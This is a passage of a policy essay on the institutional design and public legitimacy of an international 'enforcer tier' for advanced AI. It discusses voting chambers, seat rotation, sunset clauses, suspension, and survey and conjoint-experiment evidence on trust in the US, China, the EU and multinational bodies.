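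One possible protection is to let each group vote separately. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep seabed, divides its council into chambers for interests such as the largest mineral consumers, the largest investors and developing countries. According to Forethought's overview, a substantive decision needs two thirds of all members and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. An AI tier could give the excluded parties a chamber with a say over amendments, but not over every inspection. This arrangement can also deter a powerful state from joining. By the same account, the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join the Authority.

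### Changing the members without changing the treaty

Formal amendment usually requires the incumbents' consent. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council must ratify any change to the UN Charter, so each can block the removal of its own veto. At the International Monetary Fund, members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, which are meant to reflect the size of their economies. Changing the quotas requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift some quota to China and other growing economies, but the shift took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

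The IAEA can replace some of its Board members without amending its statute, because the outgoing Board designates those members each year by an ordinary majority. A country that falls behind can therefore lose its seat without having to ratify its own removal.

This flexibility depends on keeping the number of seats fixed. In 1999 the agency's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. Two thirds of them had to ratify it, and 25 years later it had still not taken effect. To avoid such a delay, the drafters of an AI treaty could write the first enlargement into the original text, perhaps as seats that open automatically after three and six years.

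When members are easy to replace, they can lose their seats for reasons other than the criterion for holding them, as South Africa did. It had sat on the Board since 1957 as the African country most advanced in nuclear technology. It mined uranium, ran a research reactor and was building an enrichment plant. In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, mainly because of apartheid. Egypt had little more than one small research reactor. South Africa had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Egypt had not ratified it either.

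The decision was plainly wrong as a judgement of technical progress. It was easier to defend as a judgement about who should help govern an international body, since the South African government denied most of its people the vote. But the Statute contained no such criterion, so the Board applied one without saying so. Any government that disliked the result could reasonably ask what other unwritten rules the Board might apply.

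The Board also achieved something close to a suspension by a simple majority. The Statute allows the suspension of a member that persistently violates it, but only by a two-thirds majority of the General Conference. Voters can therefore avoid a high threshold for removing a member by refusing to renew its seat under a lower one. An AI tier that wanted to remove members for grave abuses should state that ground openly and use the same threshold for renewal and removal.

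Losing the seat did not stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which had begun several years earlier. In August 1977, Soviet satellites found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the country went on to build six bombs. It later dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, for reasons that had much more to do with the end of the Cold War and apartheid than with the Board seat. It returned to the Board after apartheid. South Africa's enrichment technology had not come from its seat, so the Board could not take the technology back. A tier whose members held agents could have more leverage over a removed member, but only if it could also take away the agents.

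### Expiry

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless the parties renew it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of one of Forethought's notes, recommends that countries have fixed voting power under an explicitly interim and time-bound agreement. Fixed votes would spare members a constant struggle over their shares of the vote, but a bad distribution of power would last until the agreement ended.

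Forethought's draft sets a deadline for replacing its interim terms. The deadline depends partly on when AGI arrives, which an expert committee decides if necessary. The members with the most to lose from new terms would have a reason to argue that AGI had not arrived, and the draft does not specify who appoints the committee. It also has no default if the deadline passes without an agreement.

If the interim terms simply continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to settle. If the whole treaty lapsed, the limits on outside training would lapse with it, and countries might race to build their own AGI. Members could use the fear of that race to get their privileges renewed. A better default would keep those limits in force but end the members' permission to run their most advanced systems. Delay would then hurt the members, and the excluded parties could negotiate without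 risking a race.

Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes under the 1964 interim agreement, which guaranteed it at least 50.5%. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%. But American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible, because everyone expected the United States' technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make a similar bargain over AGI if it expects its lead to grow.

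Expiry also gives members a reason to behave well only while they expect renewal. A member that expects to lose its seat next year may use its agents to gain as much advantage as it can before then. Staggered terms would help a little. If a third of the seats expired each year, the other members could watch those whose terms were ending, and no single date would put the whole arrangement at risk. Expiry dates would also have to be enforceable, for example through locks on the members' chips.

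### Requalification

Under a requalification rule, members must show at regular intervals that they still meet the criteria for their seats. The choice of criteria affects how members behave. A capability test would encourage racing. If members have to keep a good safety record, they will spend more on safety but will also want to hide accidents, especially just before a review. The tier could discourage this concealment by treating a hidden accident as much worse than a reported one, and by holding some reviews at random times.

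A test of democracy is likely to have less effect on the governments that most need it. A leader taking over the courts to stay in power will probably not stop to protect a seat on an AI council. The test might still help move control of the agents to safer hands, if the other members acted early enough.

Review is also weak when members judge one another, because they may agree to be lenient. The European Union can suspend the voting rights of a country that seriously and persistently breaches its basic values, but every other government must first agree that the breach exists. The Union opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and the two governments promised to protect each other. The proceedings against Poland ended in 2024 without a vote on suspension, after Polish voters elected a different government.

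An outside panel would have less reason to be lenient. It could publish a finding that a member no longer qualified, and that member would lose its seat unless a large majority of the others voted within a month to let it stay. Members could still protect a friend, but only publicly and against the evidence.

### Suspension

Suspension temporarily takes away a member's vote or access but leaves it bound by the rules. A tier needs a penalty like this between a reprimand and expulsion, because members will hesitate to expel a member if doing so could break up the arrangement. Neither Forethought's draft nor the MIRI draft has a procedure for suspending a leading member. Under the MIRI draft, the council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, demanding that the violator give up hardware or calling for sanctions, but a council member accused of a violation could veto any of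 these.

The threat of suspension deters a member only if the member values its seat more than what it gains by breaking the rules. In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council because of the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia announced the same day that it was leaving. The Council could carry on without Russia, but an AI enforcer tier could lose the ability to monitor a dangerous project if the country running it left. The tier's rules should therefore require a suspended member to keep admitting inspectors and give it a definite way to regain its vote.

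With agents involved, the order of the steps also matters, because a member that learns it is about to lose its access could copy the models or seize the computers on its territory. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, so if the other founders voted to suspend it, they would first have to shut down the data centres there.

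## Which enforcers publics and governments accept

If the other founders voted to shut down data centres on American soil, compliance would depend largely on whether Americans believed those founders had the right to do so. A tier has sociological legitimacy when people accept its authority in this way, and it can then expect staff to let its inspectors in. If voters reject the tier, politicians can win votes by keeping the inspectors out.

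Pollsters have asked who should regulate AI, and sometimes who should run the most advanced systems. They do not appear to have asked whether a named group should hold AI agents and keep them from everyone else, so the evidence on enforcer tiers is indirect.

### Trust in the largest powers

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports the widest survey, which covers 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and in March 3,605 Americans answered the same questions about trust. Respondents said whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

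Pew Research Center (2025) found that in the median country, 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. More people distrusted the United States (48%) than trusted it, while 34% distrusted the EU. The United States and China, the two least trusted of the three, would be the only council members in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the United States would hold most of the votes in Forethought's plan. People might trust the United States and China more as a pair, because each would watch the other, but nobody asked respondents about that arrangement.

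The EU's lead is partly due to the choice of countries, since nine of the 25 are members, but the median among non-members was still 48%. The answers seem to have little to do with AI. People who liked a power in general tended to trust it on AI too, and in Indonesia and South Africa, where China is more popular than the United States, people trusted China more as a regulator. A new enforcer would probably inherit its members' reputations, including for wars and tariffs.

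People trusted their own country most to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted it and 32% distrusted it. In India, 89% trusted their country, including 71% who had a lot of trust. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so this trust is very unlikely to come from watching Indian regulators deal with it. Still, a tier that overruled the Indian government would be overruling a regulator that nearly nine in ten Indians trust. Trust was lower in the United States, where 44% trusted their country and 47% did not.

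Pew did not survey people in China, so its results do not show whether the Chinese public would accept the American inspectors that a joint council would need.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Trusting a regulator is different from trusting someone to possess the systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), is the survey that comes closest to measuring the second kind of trust. It asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

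"None of the above" was the most common answer. The researchers treat it as having no opinion, but people who distrusted every candidate would also have had to choose it. Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership. This is surprising, because 72% of the sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

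The researchers also found that, with other factors held constant, each one-point increase in the importance people gave to monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each one-point increase in concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government. People who mainly want AI supervised therefore seem more open to a multinational body than people who mainly want to beat China.

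A "multinational partnership" could mean Forethought's nine founders or a body that regularly outvotes the United States. A spring 2026 poll reported in Fathom's *AI Governance* suggests that Americans feel very differently about the two. It found that 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Support fell to about half when the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown, and fell further when the question made clear that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. In a direct choice, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred full American control.

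Republicans were the only group in that poll to prefer national control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, based on 1,007 likely voters, also found that Democrats were more supportive of international coordination and Republicans of export controls. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but this partisan difference does not obviously help its cause. Whether Americans accept a tier could therefore depend on which party's president negotiated it.

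Many Americans want scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should make that decision, polling them from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, published the results. Its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, reports that national agencies came a very close second and that about half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

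No scientific organisation has satellites or the power to seize chips, so these answers may reflect whom people want to make the decisions more than who could enforce them. Some of the approval also rests on mistakes about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on sixteen possible AI abilities, and the 15% who got no more than seven right were the only group to put technology companies first. But people who worked in technology or used AI often were also more open to letting companies decide, so ignorance does not fully explain this preference.

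Poll results differ on how far Americans trust the companies. In Fathom's poll, 61% trusted technology companies, compared with 71% for independent experts, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The different wording could explain this, since people may like a company's products but distrust its leaders. Opinion may also have changed over the summer, when there were new warnings about rogue AI agents.

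*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many of these people may want nobody to build it, so they should not be counted as supporters of a government project. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans in which 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. These people would initially oppose a tier whose members held such agents, whoever the members were. A council that banned superintelligence for its own members too, as Scher and colleagues propose, would avoid that objection.

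The Quinnipiac poll is another reason to expect resistance to a tier with agents. In it, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. A tier that kept agents for itself would reduce the danger from autonomous agents, but people would have to trust its members not to use AI to harm humanity themselves.

Recent polls provide little evidence about public trust in the armed forces, which would probably take part in any national project. Sargent and colleagues did not offer them as a choice. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, who trusted the military and universities most to build AI (GovAI, 2019). About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

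### A choice between rules in seven countries

Polls usually ask about one feature at a time, but a real treaty combines many. A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random and asks them to choose between them. If people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, because the other features were also assigned at random.

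Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

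People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government authorship and international scope each added only about 3 points. People chose whichever proposal was listed first 56% of the time and the other 44%, a gap almost four times as large as the effect of international scope. Random assignment keeps this order effect from distorting the results, but its size suggests that many people only slightly prefer international rules. About 39% of respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check, although the results were, if anything, a little stronger among those who passed.

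The averages don't show how preferences differed between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. A capability criterion would therefore first choose the governments of China and the United States, whose publics were the least interested in sharing authority. None of the three designs with named members includes Brazil, India or South Africa, so people there would probably have less say than they want.

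Support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in the workplace or policing. This is mildly encouraging for an enforcer tier, since its work would be closer to arms control. But the proposals did not specify who would make or enforce the rules, so someone who supported them might have had the United Nations in mind and might strongly object to a council of two.

### What makes people accept an international body

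Outside AI, researchers have tested more directly how an international body's features affect whether people think it legitimate. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg described such bodies in different ways to people in four countries. Both how a body made decisions and what it achieved mattered, and people cared about democracy, expertise and fairness in each. Founders therefore cannot count on good results to make up for an unfair procedure.

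A wider range of features mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies. People may be less demanding when they think their safety is at stake, which would help an enforcer tier gain acceptance. But it would also give the tier's members a reason to describe commercial decisions as security decisions.

People may also accept a good deal of authority. In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera reported a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. They found broad support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving more control to bodies that represent people. This result is weak evidence about an enforcer tier, because every respondent's country already belonged to the UN. People who would accept binding decisions from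 a body in which their government votes might not accept them from one that excludes it.

An international body's approval can make the use of force more acceptable, at least to the public of the country using it. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Joseph Grieco and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention. An endorsement from the UN or NATO increased support among people who lacked confidence in the president. Americans might also be more willing to support a strike on a foreign data centre if other countries had endorsed it. The experiment did not survey people in the country where the troops would land.

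Approval can also be easy to destroy. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2021) tested messages about international organisations on people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Criticism changed people's views more than praise did, and messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. A government that had just failed an inspection could therefore do a lot of damage to the tier's public support by calling the inspectors spies, even if the accusation was false, and the tier's reply would probably have less effect. Friendly governments can also keep up support for a tier that no longer deserves it.

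An experiment about an enforcer tier would have to vary its membership, whether the respondent's own country had a seat, whether the members held agents and whether they could use force. It should also test whether people accept rulings against their own country, because such a ruling may change the minds of people who approve of the body in general. Researchers could tell people in Nigeria or Indonesia that the tier had ordered a data centre in their country to close, and ask whether their government should obey.

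### What governments vote for

Governments have also shown what they will accept, though mostly in decisions about bodies with very little power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. A month later Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States then voted against appointing the panel's experts, but 117 countries voted in favour, and 74 abstained or did not vote.

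Those 117 votes are weak evidence of support for an enforcer, because governments gave up nothing by approving a panel with no power over them. The votes do show that many governments will accept a body whose members they helped to appoint, even when the leading AI power objects.

A vote on autonomous weapons dealt more directly with limits. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 156 to 5 for further work towards an international instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The United States and Russia were among the five. Supporting limits is easier for governments that are unlikely to build such weapons soon than for those with advanced programmes, which would have to give something up. This division could be reversed in an enforcer tier made up of the strongest powers, whose members could support a restriction that mainly binds others.

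Washington has been more willing to accept rules written by companies. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the companies' own boards would receive the audits and that no public authority could impose sanctions. He also complains that governments of the Global South had no part in the agreement, though this is a commentator's view and not an official protest. The American public may also be dissatisfied. The Quinnipiac poll, published the day after the lunch, found that 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

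Some governments have objected to exclusive groups. When Li Qiang proposed China's AI organisation in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same month, the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. These statements are consistent with Buchanan and Keohane's prediction that a coalition of democracies would face hostility.

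It is hard to tell how much of this opposition is principled. China defends its own veto in the Security Council, and it might object less to a two-member council if it held one of the seats. India and the United Arab Emirates joined the BRICS call for a central role for the UN, but sixteen months later both signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Founders could probably win over some critical governments by offering them seats, but the remaining critics would then have fewer allies and no more say than before.
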